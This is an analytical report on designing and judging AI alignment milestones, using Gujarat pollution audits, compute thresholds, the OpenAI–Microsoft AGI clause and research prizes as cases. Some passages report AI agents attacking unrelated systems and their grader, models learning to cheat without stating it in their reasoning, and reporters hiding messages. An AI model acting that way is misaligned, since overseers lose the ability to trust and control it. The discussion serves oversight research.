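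Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative for two years at about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to these plants and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings had been closer to the engineers' earned more.

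Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely. This result also held within firms that worked under both systems at the same time, so hiring more honest firms does not seem to explain it. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit.

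Honest auditing cost more. Plants in the comparison group paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the cost of taking and analysing the samples, which suggests that some auditors never took them all. The new fee was 45,000 rupees, roughly $400 more at the time.

The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them all together. They think the changes depend on each other. Higher pay alone would not stop a plant from bribing its auditor, and repeat visits would be a weak deterrent if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to find work. Pollution is also much easier to measure than alignment. An engineer can return to the same chimney ten days later, whereas a second evaluator of an AI system may disagree with the first about what to measure. A milestone based on a defined test resembles the Gujarat audits more than one based on a safety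 case does.

### Where inspectors look

Some of the same researchers ran another experiment in Gujarat on how much freedom inspectors should have. The regulator more than doubled inspections at a randomly chosen group of plants. According to J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in such experiments, the regulator had to allocate the added visits at random within that group instead of choosing which plants to visit. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) found that the added visits barely improved compliance.

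When the regulator could choose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on those it expected to be dirtiest. These might receive ten inspections a year, while half of all plants received less than one. In the researchers' simulations, inspections the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. That estimate depends on their model of how plants and the regulator behave. They also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution.

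Experience at Vogtle supports the same conclusion. The NRC had chosen in advance which ITAAC its staff must inspect. The construction schedule often slipped, and inspectors then wasted time "chasing" those items while other work went on around them. The NRC now recommends letting inspectors choose a representative sample as construction proceeds.

Neither example supports leaving the pass mark open. Gujarat's pollution limits and Vogtle's acceptance criteria were fixed throughout, and the useful discretion was over where to look. This suggests that an alignment evaluator should be free to follow up a suspicious training run or an odd transcript even if the milestone itself is a rule.

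Letting inspectors choose where to look is harder to defend if they may be corrupt or captured. Some random checks would still be useful in that case, because the company being judged can't predict them or arrange to avoid them.

### Who judges AI developers

For most claims about alignment, the developer still runs the tests, writes the report and decides what to do. Outsiders receive its evidence late or incomplete. Anthropic's published risk report, for example, is redacted. Outside evaluators have sometimes found what a developer missed, as they did when Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests.

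Outside evaluators have also investigated incidents after they happened. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a repository for open-source AI, and in August METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, published an investigation. The agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and had also tried to break into the grader that was evaluating them. Such attacks are a new kind of threat to any milestone that a computer scores. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers later learned of an earlier incident OpenAI had kept quiet about, in which its agents took over a German programming wiki and made more than 15,000 edits. An adjudicator who relies on developers' disclosures may never learn of such an incident.

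In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed a remedy. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and named METR as the kind of organisation that might do the work. The evaluators are to check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment. According to Nolan, they have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and may publish their findings without the company's editorial control. (Amodei also wants governments to require this of other developers.)

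This could answer part of Feakins and colleagues' criticism, because the evaluators' remit covers training processes as well as finished models. They could see whether a safety argument influenced decisions during training, whereas a panel that received only the final document would have to take this on trust. Their daily presence should also make it harder for a developer to show them only its best runs.

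The commitment is weaker than the Gujarat reforms, which took the choice and payment of auditors away from the plants, repeated a sample of the auditors' measurements, and eventually rewarded accuracy. Access and a right to publish do none of these things. If Anthropic can choose the evaluators and end the arrangement, the evaluators have a reason to stay on good terms with the company, even if nobody asks them to soften a finding.

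Amodei cites banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee, but it is a mixed precedent. Behn and colleagues found that German banks understated their risks using models their supervisors had approved. Having an independent number to compare with the bank's own helped there, so embedded evaluators may need the time and computing power to run their own tests.

The tasks that Amodei lists also involve reporting more than deciding. Evaluators can report that a model failed a test or that the company broke a commitment, but someone must also have the authority to withhold the payment or permission tied to the milestone.

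### The AGI clause

OpenAI and Microsoft spent years trying to settle who would judge whether a milestone had been met. The milestone concerned capability, not alignment, but a great deal of money depended on it. Under their partnership, which began in 2019, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and OpenAI said that its own board would determine when it had achieved this. The milestone was therefore a standard, judged by the board of the company that stood to gain from declaring it met.

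*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites a December 2024 report in *The Information* that an unpublished 2023 agreement between the companies used a financial test. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This test is much closer to a rule, but it is a poor proxy for general intelligence. A very popular product with narrow abilities might meet it, and a brilliant system that was expensive to run might not. It also left room for argument, because judging what a system is able to earn requires a forecast.

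In October 2025 the companies announced a new arrangement in which OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. This dealt with the conflict of interest, but the panel would still have to apply a contested concept. The companies also limited how much depended on the panel. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, among the most valuable terms at stake, would end when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first.

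In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said that the definition and the process had not changed, but two months later they appear to have dropped both. Under the terms they announced on 27 April, Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes from that phrase that the clause no longer applies, as does *The Verge*.

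It is very easy to decide whether a calendar date has passed or a cap on payments has been reached. Such terms suited OpenAI and Microsoft, which mainly needed to know how long each would be paid and what each could use. A funder or regulator who wants evidence that a model is aligned can't rely on them, because a date will arrive whether or not anyone has made progress.

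## What happens to a milestone when research overtakes it?

A milestone can become outdated even if nobody games it, because its text stays the same while the field changes. The measure may stop tracking the goal, researchers may abandon the method the drafter expected them to use, or a danger may appear that the milestone does not mention. A panel applying a standard can respond to these changes at its next meeting, while a rule has to be amended, but in both cases the people who can update the milestone can also weaken it.

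### When the measure stops tracking the goal

The clearest example is a capability threshold. Several laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to identify the AI models that need the most scrutiny. Under the EU's AI Act, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

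Compute is convenient to regulate because developers can estimate it before training, so they know early whether the law will apply, and whoever runs the data centre may be able to check the figure. But *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also lists five weaknesses. Models that handle different media need very different amounts of compute. Better algorithms achieve the same performance with fewer operations. The total doesn't measure how widely people use a model. Developers are shifting compute from training to answering questions, which a training total leaves out. And when one model learns from another's output, it is unclear whose operations to count.

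Because of these weaknesses, a fixed threshold ends up excluding capable models and including unremarkable ones. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* puts the historical doubling time of algorithmic efficiency at about 16 months. At that pace, a developer could match today's 10^26-operation model in four years with an eighth of the compute, and the new model would fall below a 10^26 threshold. Meanwhile, as budgets grow, unremarkable models exceed the threshold. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 operations, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028.

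Governments have been slow to respond. The European Commission can change the EU threshold without new legislation, but *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The Act leaves some room for judgement. A developer above the threshold can contest the presumption by showing that its model lacks the relevant capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge, and a scientific panel can alert the regulator to a dangerous model below the threshold.

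California's SB 53 sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can act on the advice. An earlier version would have let the Attorney General adjust the definitions, according to the analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). New York went further and now defines a "large frontier developer" by revenue instead of compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, though legislators made the change to match California's law and not because the old test had failed.

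Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute works best as a first filter that takes little effort to apply, to pick out models for closer examination, and that policymakers should be able to replace a metric as well as change its value. American export controls on supercomputers show why a metric may need replacing. In 1991 the government restricted exports of computers that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. As ordinary computers improved, it raised the limit six times, reaching 85 billion in 2000. By then, buyers could link ordinary machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so no value of the limit would have worked, but the government kept the metric until 2006.

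That history comes from *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank. Governance misspecification occurs when a legal rule relies on a proxy that fails to serve the rule's purpose. The Institute borrows the idea from AI safety, where researchers distinguish what designers want, what they tell the system to pursue, and what it does. OpenAI trained an AI to play a boat-racing game by rewarding points instead of finishing position, and it learned to circle endlessly, collecting bonuses and crashing. For a law, the three counterparts are its purpose, its text, and its effects once courts and officials apply it.

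### When researchers abandon the method

In 1992 the US Congress assumed that people would soon copy music at home on digital audio tape. It wrote a detailed royalty scheme for digital recorders, but its definition of a digital recording left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. Digital tape never caught on in homes. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court held that the law did not cover the device, while acknowledging that this would "effectively eviscerate the Act".

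In alignment, OpenAI tied an ambitious target to a particular plan. In July 2023 it announced a "Superalignment" team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, which aimed to solve alignment for superintelligent AI in four years, by July 2027. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) explains the plan, which was to build a trustworthy AI about as good at alignment research as a human, then use it to solve the rest of the problem. Leike and Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team.

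Work on the method continued after OpenAI abandoned the team, since Leike went on to work on automated alignment research at Anthropic. Suppose, though, that a funder had promised to pay for "a human-level automated alignment researcher by July 2027". The phrase implies that AI would reach human level at research all at once. But models have become much better than people at some research tasks while remaining worse at others, so the adjudicator would have to decide which tasks count. The funder might also pay a group that built a brilliant automated researcher but could not tell whether to trust its findings, while a group that made superintelligence safe by another route would get nothing.

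The broader aim of solving alignment for superintelligence would still have applied after a change of method, but OpenAI named no test or outside judge for it. Anyone judging it in 2027 would face the difficulties that Carlsmith's definition raises. A drafter may have good reason to name a method. If a funder specifically wants better interpretability tools, the milestone can reasonably lapse when researchers stop believing in them.

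### When a new danger appears

Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. A drafter could rely on this and write a rule requiring that a monitor that reads the model's reasoning catch at least 95% of attempted sabotage. The rule assumes that the reasoning that matters appears in words, and that may not remain true. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao et al., 2024) describes small models that feed their internal state back into themselves instead of turning each step into text. If developers adopted such a design for frontier models, the monitor would have little reasoning to read.

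A developer might then still pass, for example if the model happened to write down its plan in the test cases. The 95% would be accurate for those cases, but the rule would give the adjudicator no basis for asking about reasoning that never became text. A panel asked whether monitoring was "adequate" could ask about it, if somebody told the panel how the new model worked.

The test could also lose its value while models still reason in words. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker et al., 2025) found that when a model was penalised heavily for writing down an intention to cheat, it learned to cheat without writing the intention down.

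A rival can exploit this kind of omission. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle, so they were never technically in orbit. They could have reached the United States while avoiding its early-warning radar. The Americans extended their warning systems, and the Soviets agreed to a better-worded ban in 1979.

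### Broader wording can fail too

Writing less specifically can also cause problems, as it did in some of the Institute's cases. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* describes a 1998 copyright law that Congress meant to target "black boxes", physical devices for piracy. The law banned any "technology" designed for that purpose. Pirates used software instead, and courts applied the ban to computer code and even to links to websites that offered it, which brought the law into tension with freedom of speech.

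The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization". Read literally, this covers using social media at work against company policy. Courts eventually narrowed the phrase, but only after prosecutors had charged people for breaking a website's terms of service. As with a standard, courts supplied much of the phrase's meaning after people had acted, and the delay harmed those defendants.

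The Institute advises avoiding proxies where possible, stating the purpose in the text, reviewing the rule regularly and updating it quickly. It concedes that little evidence shows whether purpose clauses work, and that agencies often treat reviews as a formality. Officials can update rules quickly when they care enough. After the US restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022, Nvidia modified its chips to comply and sold the new versions in China. A year later the government banned those too, with less than a week's notice.

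*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that replacing each test that stops working treats a general problem as a series of local ones. It calls for oversight that can detect when its own instruments are failing. For a milestone, this could mean re-examining a few of the passing models each year by a different method. If the two methods' results increasingly differed, the drafter would know to review the test before a serious failure.

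### An update can also be a concession

People who ask for an update often stand to gain from it. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany pushed to raise the EU's compute threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has long warned about the technology's dangers, also supported revising it. A higher threshold could therefore be a technical correction, a favour to industry, or both.

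Delay can also produce concessions. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated 2026) reports that the EU asked two standards bodies to write technical standards for high-risk AI systems. They missed the April 2025 deadline and an extended one that August. The missing technical standards were one of the reasons for postponing the duties themselves, some to August 2028.

Relaxing a rule is at least visible, because somebody has to change the text. SB 53 adds to that visibility by requiring large developers to publish any material change to their safety frameworks, with a justification, within 30 days. A panel can relax a standard without amending it, by accepting slightly weaker evidence as "adequate" than it did the year before, and may not notice that it has done so.

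### Time inconsistency

Even a well-meaning decision-maker may be unable to keep to a good plan. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if the planner will later want to depart from it without having learned anything new. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody built houses there, so it announces that it will not pay for flood defences. But once the houses exist, defending them is worth the money. People foresee this, so they build, and the government ends up paying for defences it never wanted.

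Patents restrict copying because inventors who expected to be copied would have less reason to invent, even though the public would gain if anyone could copy a product once it exists. A funder that offers a prize for an alignment breakthrough faces a similar problem, since it no longer needs to pay once the winner has published. Researchers will trust the offer more if its terms are hard to reinterpret.

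A developer facing a release milestone resembles the people in Kydland and Prescott's example who build on a flood plain because they expect the government to protect them later. Like the single large bank in Kotowski and colleagues' model, the developer can foresee that the regulator will hesitate to reject a finished product, so it may invest less in alignment. Kydland and Prescott's solution is to bind the decision-maker to a rule, but a rule chosen in advance can't make use of what people learn later.

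### Discretion inside a fixed limit

Later economists looked for the best compromise. *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe, 2005) considers a central bank that knows more about the economy than the public does, but is tempted to stimulate it with surprise inflation. A fixed inflation rate would prevent the bank from using its knowledge, and full discretion would produce too much inflation. Under the paper's assumptions, the best arrangement is a cap on inflation, with the bank free to choose any rate below it. The cap should be tighter when the temptation is stronger relative to the importance of what the bank knows, and if the temptation is strong enough, the bank should have no discretion.

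*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) reaches a similar result for a person who expects to learn more about their needs but also to be tempted to overspend. The best plan always includes a minimum level of saving, and under certain conditions on how likely different needs are, it requires nothing else.

A simplified example with invented figures shows why a limit helps. A developer has promised 18 months of safety work before releasing a model. New research may make some of that work unnecessary, and only the developer knows how much. The right reduction is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 months. Because of competition, the developer always wants to cut b months more than the right amount. The harm from a wrong reduction is the square of the error in months.

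The regulator can't ask the developer for the right figure, because the developer would exaggerate, but it can set a maximum reduction, c. The developer reaches this limit whenever the right reduction is above c − b. The best limit equals the average right reduction in those cases, since otherwise moving it would help:

c = (c − b + 10) / 2, so c = 10 − b

| Extra months the developer wants to cut (b) | Average harm if everyone must cut 5 months | Average harm with full discretion | Best limit, in months | Average harm with that limit |
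|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 1 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 8.3 | 4 | 8 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 8.3 | 16 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 25 | 5 | 8.3 |

With a bias of 2 months, the developer cuts too much whenever the right reduction is below 6 months, but its cut still depends on what it knows. In the remaining cases the limit holds the cut to 8 months, which is right on average. With a bias of 4 months, full discretion is much worse than a fixed cut of 5 months, but limited discretion is slightly better than both. With a bias of 5 months, the developer always cuts by the maximum allowed, so its knowledge makes no difference.

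Athey and colleagues find that, under their conditions, a regulator cannot improve on the simple cap with a more elaborate bargain, such as allowing a large reduction now in return for a smaller one next time.

### Where alignment departs from the models

These results depend on the party with discretion knowing the right answer. A central bank may have good private forecasts, but a developer may not know whether its own model is aligned, especially if the model recognises when it is being tested. Discretion is less valuable in that case. Outside evaluators with good access also reduce its value, because they can learn some of what only the developer knew.

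The drafter also has to know the range of possible situations and roughly how biased the developer is. In the example, the right reduction was never below zero. If a new danger meant the developer needed 24 months of safety work instead of 18, even a strict limit on reductions would let it release too early. Changes in competitive pressure can also increase the bias, and a limit suited to a bias of 1 month would be too loose for a bias of 4 months.

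Releasing too early and releasing too late are unlikely to be equally harmful. Suppose an error of a given size does k times as much harm when the developer releases too early as when it releases too late. The best limit in the example is then 10 − b√k. With a bias b of 2 months, the limit falls from 8 months to 6 if early release is four times as harmful, and to 2 if it is sixteen times as harmful, which leaves no useful discretion. If a single early release could be catastrophic and irreversible, the argument for flexibility becomes very weak, unless the developer can use that flexibility only to be more cautious.

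The limit must also be enforceable. Athey and colleagues assume that society can impose the cap on the central bank, and a saver can put money in an account that does not allow early withdrawals. But a developer that writes its own policy can rewrite the limit, so an outside party needs to enforce it.

Inflation is a good quantity to cap because it means much the same thing from one decade to the next. A limit defined by training compute or a benchmark score could become outdated, like any other rule. A minimum period of outside testing before release would stay meaningful for longer, although the testers would still have to decide what to test.

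## How should a funder write an alignment milestone?

A funder can enforce a milestone by withholding payment, so enforcement is easier for a funder than for a regulator. What the milestone has to specify depends on when the funder pays. A staged grant pays a chosen team in instalments as it reaches agreed checkpoints. A prize pays whoever succeeds, after they have done the work at their own expense. An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product at a stated price if somebody develops it.

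The milestones in a staged grant can be fairly rough, because a mistake usually costs the funder one instalment and the funder can discuss it with the team. A prize has to persuade strangers to spend their own money, so they need to trust the criteria for winning and the judge. An advance market commitment needs the same trust. It also needs a product description that rules out useless versions, and a buyer who will still want the product years later.

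### Harrison and the Board of Longitude

In 1714 sailors had no reliable way to find their longitude at sea. That year, Britain's Longitude Act offered £10,000 for a method accurate to within one degree, £15,000 for two-thirds of a degree and £20,000 for half a degree, tested on a voyage to the West Indies. These terms were rules. The Act also set a standard by requiring that the method be tried and found "practicable and useful at sea". A group of commissioners, later known as the Board of Longitude, would decide whether a method qualified.

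John Harrison, a carpenter turned clockmaker, spent decades building a timekeeper that would stay accurate on a moving ship. The top reward allowed an error of at most two minutes, because the Earth turns through half a degree in that time. On a voyage to Jamaica in 1761–62, Harrison's watch was out by about five seconds. The Board was not satisfied, because nobody knew Jamaica's longitude precisely enough and one good voyage might have been luck. On a second trial, to Barbados in 1764, the watch was out by about 39 seconds, a third of the permitted error, after nearly seven weeks.

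The Board accepted this result but would not pay the full £20,000. It wanted to know how the watch worked and whether others could copy it, since a single watch was no use to a fleet. In 1765 Parliament wrote those conditions into a new Act, under which Harrison would get half the money for explaining the mechanism and the other half once it was clear that others could build such watches. He thought the Board had changed the terms after he had passed. He explained the watch and received the first half. In 1773, after he appealed to the king, Parliament granted him another £8,750, but the Board never paid anyone the full reward.

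Both sides had a reasonable case. A watch that only Harrison could make would have saved few ships, and "practicable and useful" can easily be read to require that others could make it too. But the Board decided what the phrase required only after it had seen the watch, when it was too late for Harrison to work on something else instead. The original Act could have said how many copies an inventor had to produce and at what cost. The Board also had a conflict of interest. Nevil Maskelyne, who helped to judge the Barbados trial and later joined the Board as Astronomer Royal, favoured a rival method based on the position of the Moon.

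AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the institute would not yet pay its prize for Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, although software had checked every step. The prize rules also require mathematicians to understand the proof and broadly accept it. A funder offering a prize for alignment theory should decide in advance whether to require this too. It may well want to, because people who rely on a proof about an AI system need to know what the proof assumes.

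### A promised market for vaccines

Pneumococcus is a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In the 2000s it killed hundreds of thousands of young children a year, mostly in poor countries. Manufacturers had little reason to build factories to supply those countries, and buyers might force the price down once the factories existed. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to top up the price of suitable vaccines, and the scheme began in 2009. Manufacturers could get about $7 for each of their early doses if they agreed to supply later ones for no more than $3.50.

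A target product profile defined which vaccines were suitable. For example, a vaccine had to cover the strains responsible for at least 60% of serious pneumococcal disease in the region, including three named strains, and require no more than three doses in a child's first year. This ruled out the vaccine already on sale in rich countries, which lacked two of the three named strains. An independent committee decided whether each product met the profile. Countries also had to ask for the vaccine, so a product that met the profile could still earn little if no country wanted it.

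GSK and Pfizer signed the first supply agreements in 2010. Both vaccines were already well advanced when the donors made the commitment, so the case is better evidence that such a promise can get factories built than that it can get something invented. The donors could also write a good profile because scientists already knew which strains were making children ill, whereas nobody has comparable knowledge of which tests would catch a misaligned model.

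An alignment funder could still use this instrument for a narrow product, such as a monitor that catches attempted sabotage. The main buyers would be a few AI developers, who might prefer a monitor that rarely raises the alarm. It would be safer to have an independent committee approve the product and the fund pay for it, so that suppliers gain nothing by making a monitor lenient.

### NASA's cargo contracts

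In 2006 NASA agreed to pay SpaceX up to $278 million and Rocketplane Kistler up to $207 million to develop new ways to get supplies to the International Space Station. Each company negotiated its own list of milestones with NASA, and each milestone had a fixed price. The lists included design reviews, hardware tests and demonstration flights, but also raising private investment, because NASA was covering only part of the cost.

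Rocketplane Kistler could not raise the money. NASA gave it extra time, then ended the agreement in October 2007 after paying about $32 million. NASA held a new competition for the remaining funds, and Orbital Sciences won. SpaceX's capsule reached the station in 2012 and Orbital's in 2013.

The financing milestone was a poor measure of whether a company could build a rocket, but it exposed a failing project early, when stopping was still cheap. NASA and the companies could also change the milestones by agreement, and NASA later added tests to both surviving projects, with money to pay for them. Such changes are easier in a staged grant than in a prize, where the funder can't negotiate with competitors it has never met.

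NASA had a great advantage over an alignment funder because everyone would know whether the cargo had arrived. An alignment team may reach every checkpoint and still end up with a method that doesn't work on the next generation of models. NASA's agreement about how to handle failure is the part of its approach that carries over best. A grant can state beforehand which missed milestones will end it, how much extra time the team may have, and where the unspent money will go.

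### The winning system that Netflix didn't use

Also in 2006, Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own software. It published about 100 million ratings for competitors to learn from and kept others secret for the test. A team won in 2009 with an improvement of 10.06%. Another team had the same score to four decimal places but submitted its entry 20 minutes later.

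The rule itself worked very well, since even a tie produced a clear winner. But Netflix never used the complete winning system. It did use two of the methods behind a smaller progress prize awarded in 2007. Netflix said in 2012 that the full system's extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering effort. By then it had also moved from mailing DVDs to streaming, so it could see what people watched and had less need to predict their ratings.

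Netflix could have required the winner to be practical, but then it might have had to argue over what counts as practical, as the Board of Longitude did. A cap on each entry's computing power would cover part of what "practical" means and still be a rule. Smaller prizes along the way also help, because the funder can end the contest or change the target when its needs change.

### The prize for eliciting latent knowledge

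The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, ran a prize in early 2022 that was much closer to a standard. It was for work on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of how to train a model to tell people honestly what it knows. In ARC's example, an AI guards a diamond and predicts what a camera will show. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the AI may have worked out that the diamond is gone. People train a "reporter" to answer questions about what the AI knows. The reporter might learn to translate the AI's knowledge faithfully, or to say whatever a person watching the video would believe. Both strategies give the same answers in every case people can check, so ordinary training may not favour the honest one.

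ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* asked for a training method that survived every counterexample ARC had published. An entry could win $5,000 without solving the problem if it forced ARC to think of a new way for the method to fail. An entry that ARC had not considered could earn up to $50,000 if it was promising enough or took a new idea to defeat. When ARC published a counterexample to one entry, later entries had to survive it too. ARC warned that the rules were not fully precise and that it would award prizes at its discretion, but it offered to look at rough outlines and tell people whether they were on track.

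ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The hardest question for the judges was what made a counterexample new. Some entrants suggested rewarding the reporter for answers that were useful to a second AI. ARC objected that the reporter could pass hidden information to the second AI through its choice of words. It thought a reporter could almost always do this, so it gave those entries only honourable mentions. Entries that prevented this won prizes, because ARC then needed a further assumption for its counterexample, such as a reporter that hides messages in claims about things nobody can check.

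ARC admitted that it had made "many fuzzy judgment calls", that its standards had shifted slightly between the two halves of the contest, and that it did not have time to correct its mistakes. One entrant argued in the comments that ARC's counterexample did not apply to their proposal. The ARC researcher who replied conceded that they had at first misremembered the proposal and might have misunderstood it. Most people will accept this kind of judging for $5,000, but they would be much less likely to if they had spent years on an entry, as Harrison had.

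An uncertain timetable can discourage people from entering. ARC originally reserved the right to close the contest early, and one reader commented under *Prizes for ELK proposals* that this made them significantly more hesitant to start. ARC later set a deadline of 15 February.

Most entries explored approaches that ARC had already considered, so the prize produced fewer new ideas than one might expect from its size. But ARC had said from the start that a major purpose was to help people understand the problem well enough to contribute. ARC continued the research itself and later published a paper on a mathematical question it considered central to the problem. An earlier contest, the AI Alignment Prize of 2017–2019, had more trouble keeping people interested. According to the online forum LessWrong, its four rounds drew 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries, and the organisers blamed a lack of prestige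 and the demands on their own time.

### ARC tries a score

In 2026 ARC launched a contest with a numerical target. Competitors get the internal weights of a small, randomly generated neural network and have to estimate its average output. Whoever gets the lowest error within a fixed computing budget wins. ARC eventually wants to answer questions such as whether an AI system would undermine human control in some unusual situation. Running the system on many inputs might miss such situations, so ARC hopes for methods of working out the answer from the weights.

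The first main round opened in June with $50,000 in prizes. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best entries tended to be variations on sampling, which means running the network on many inputs. ARC had hoped a different kind of method would score best, so for the second round, worth $100,000, the organisers made the networks four times wider and half as deep to make that kind of method more competitive.

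The organisers also had to stop competitors from getting around the computing budget. ARC had warned at the launch that its tool for counting operations was "definitely hackable". In the first round, competitors could do calculations outside the tool, which counted against their budget according to how long they took. The second round banned this. The new rules list forbidden techniques and also forbid any other mechanism with the same effect. That last clause is a standard, so the organisers don't have to predict every trick. They also cut the number of attempts from 50 a day to 10.

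Besides the prizes for the best scores, ARC set aside $10,000 in the first round and $20,000 in the second for the method that most improves its understanding of the problem. ARC is less interested in code that works for reasons nobody can understand. According to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), ARC will probably start by reading the write-ups of the highest-scoring entries, which saves the judges a lot of reading. Competitors may use AI without limit, but they must disclose it and label any explanation they haven't checked.

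### What the large funders ask for

Grants pay for far more alignment research than these contests do, and most grant money depends on a judgement made before the work starts. The Alignment Project, run by the UK's AI Security Institute, received more than 800 applications in its first round. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Applicants had to satisfy five criteria, all of them standards: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability (roughly, whether anyone could use the results) and the team's ability to deliver. Each shortlisted team worked with a research sponsor to improve its proposal, but the sponsor did not sit on the panel that assessed it, because sponsors might become advocates for their own teams.

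The test becomes more like a rule after the award, because the funder's project team checks whether grantees have delivered what they agreed. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) lists research papers, code, experiments and prototypes among the acceptable deliverables. If a grantee can't finish, the funder may end the funding or ask for some of it back after a formal review. A grantee whose method fails could therefore still be paid in full if it promised an experiment and not a particular result. This seems right for exploratory research.

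The funders awarded over £27 million in that round, or about £450,000 per project. They had planned to open another round in summer 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme that year as unlikely. Researchers can't work towards a funder's milestone for long if they don't know whether the funder will keep offering grants.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a backer of the Alignment Project, has also funded work on mathematical safety guarantees through its Safeguarded AI programme. Milestones for this work can be more rule-like than in most alignment research because computers can check proofs.

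Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, relies more openly on its judgment of the people it funds. It expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, up from $351 million in 2025, and aims to fund teams generously when it believes in them (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026). A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for him to set up an institute.

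Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108 million of this is a base and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. Neither condition measures alignment. This can be defended, because Resolution is prepared to find that alignment is hard and to show why, and a payment that depended on favourable findings would give it a reason to ignore evidence of difficulty.

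Some funders use numbers to reach these judgements. At the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, the first assessor scores an application from −5 to +5, and other managers can then add their own scores. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* puts the likely threshold for approval at an average score between 2.5 and 3. The threshold is fixed, but each score is one person's opinion of the proposal, so an applicant can't predict whether they will pass.

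### Backing people or paying for results

A prize can save a funder from deciding whom to back. In an invented example, 20 teams could each spend £200,000 on a problem. Four of them have a 25% chance of solving it and the other 16 have a 1% chance, but only the teams know which they are. If the funder funds all 20 teams with grants, it spends £4 million and has a 73% chance of at least one success.

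Now suppose that it offers a prize of £1.2 million instead, and draws lots if several teams succeed. A weak team could expect to win at most £12,000 on average, so it stays out. A strong team could expect about £205,000, which just covers its costs. If all four strong teams enter, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.75^4 = 68%

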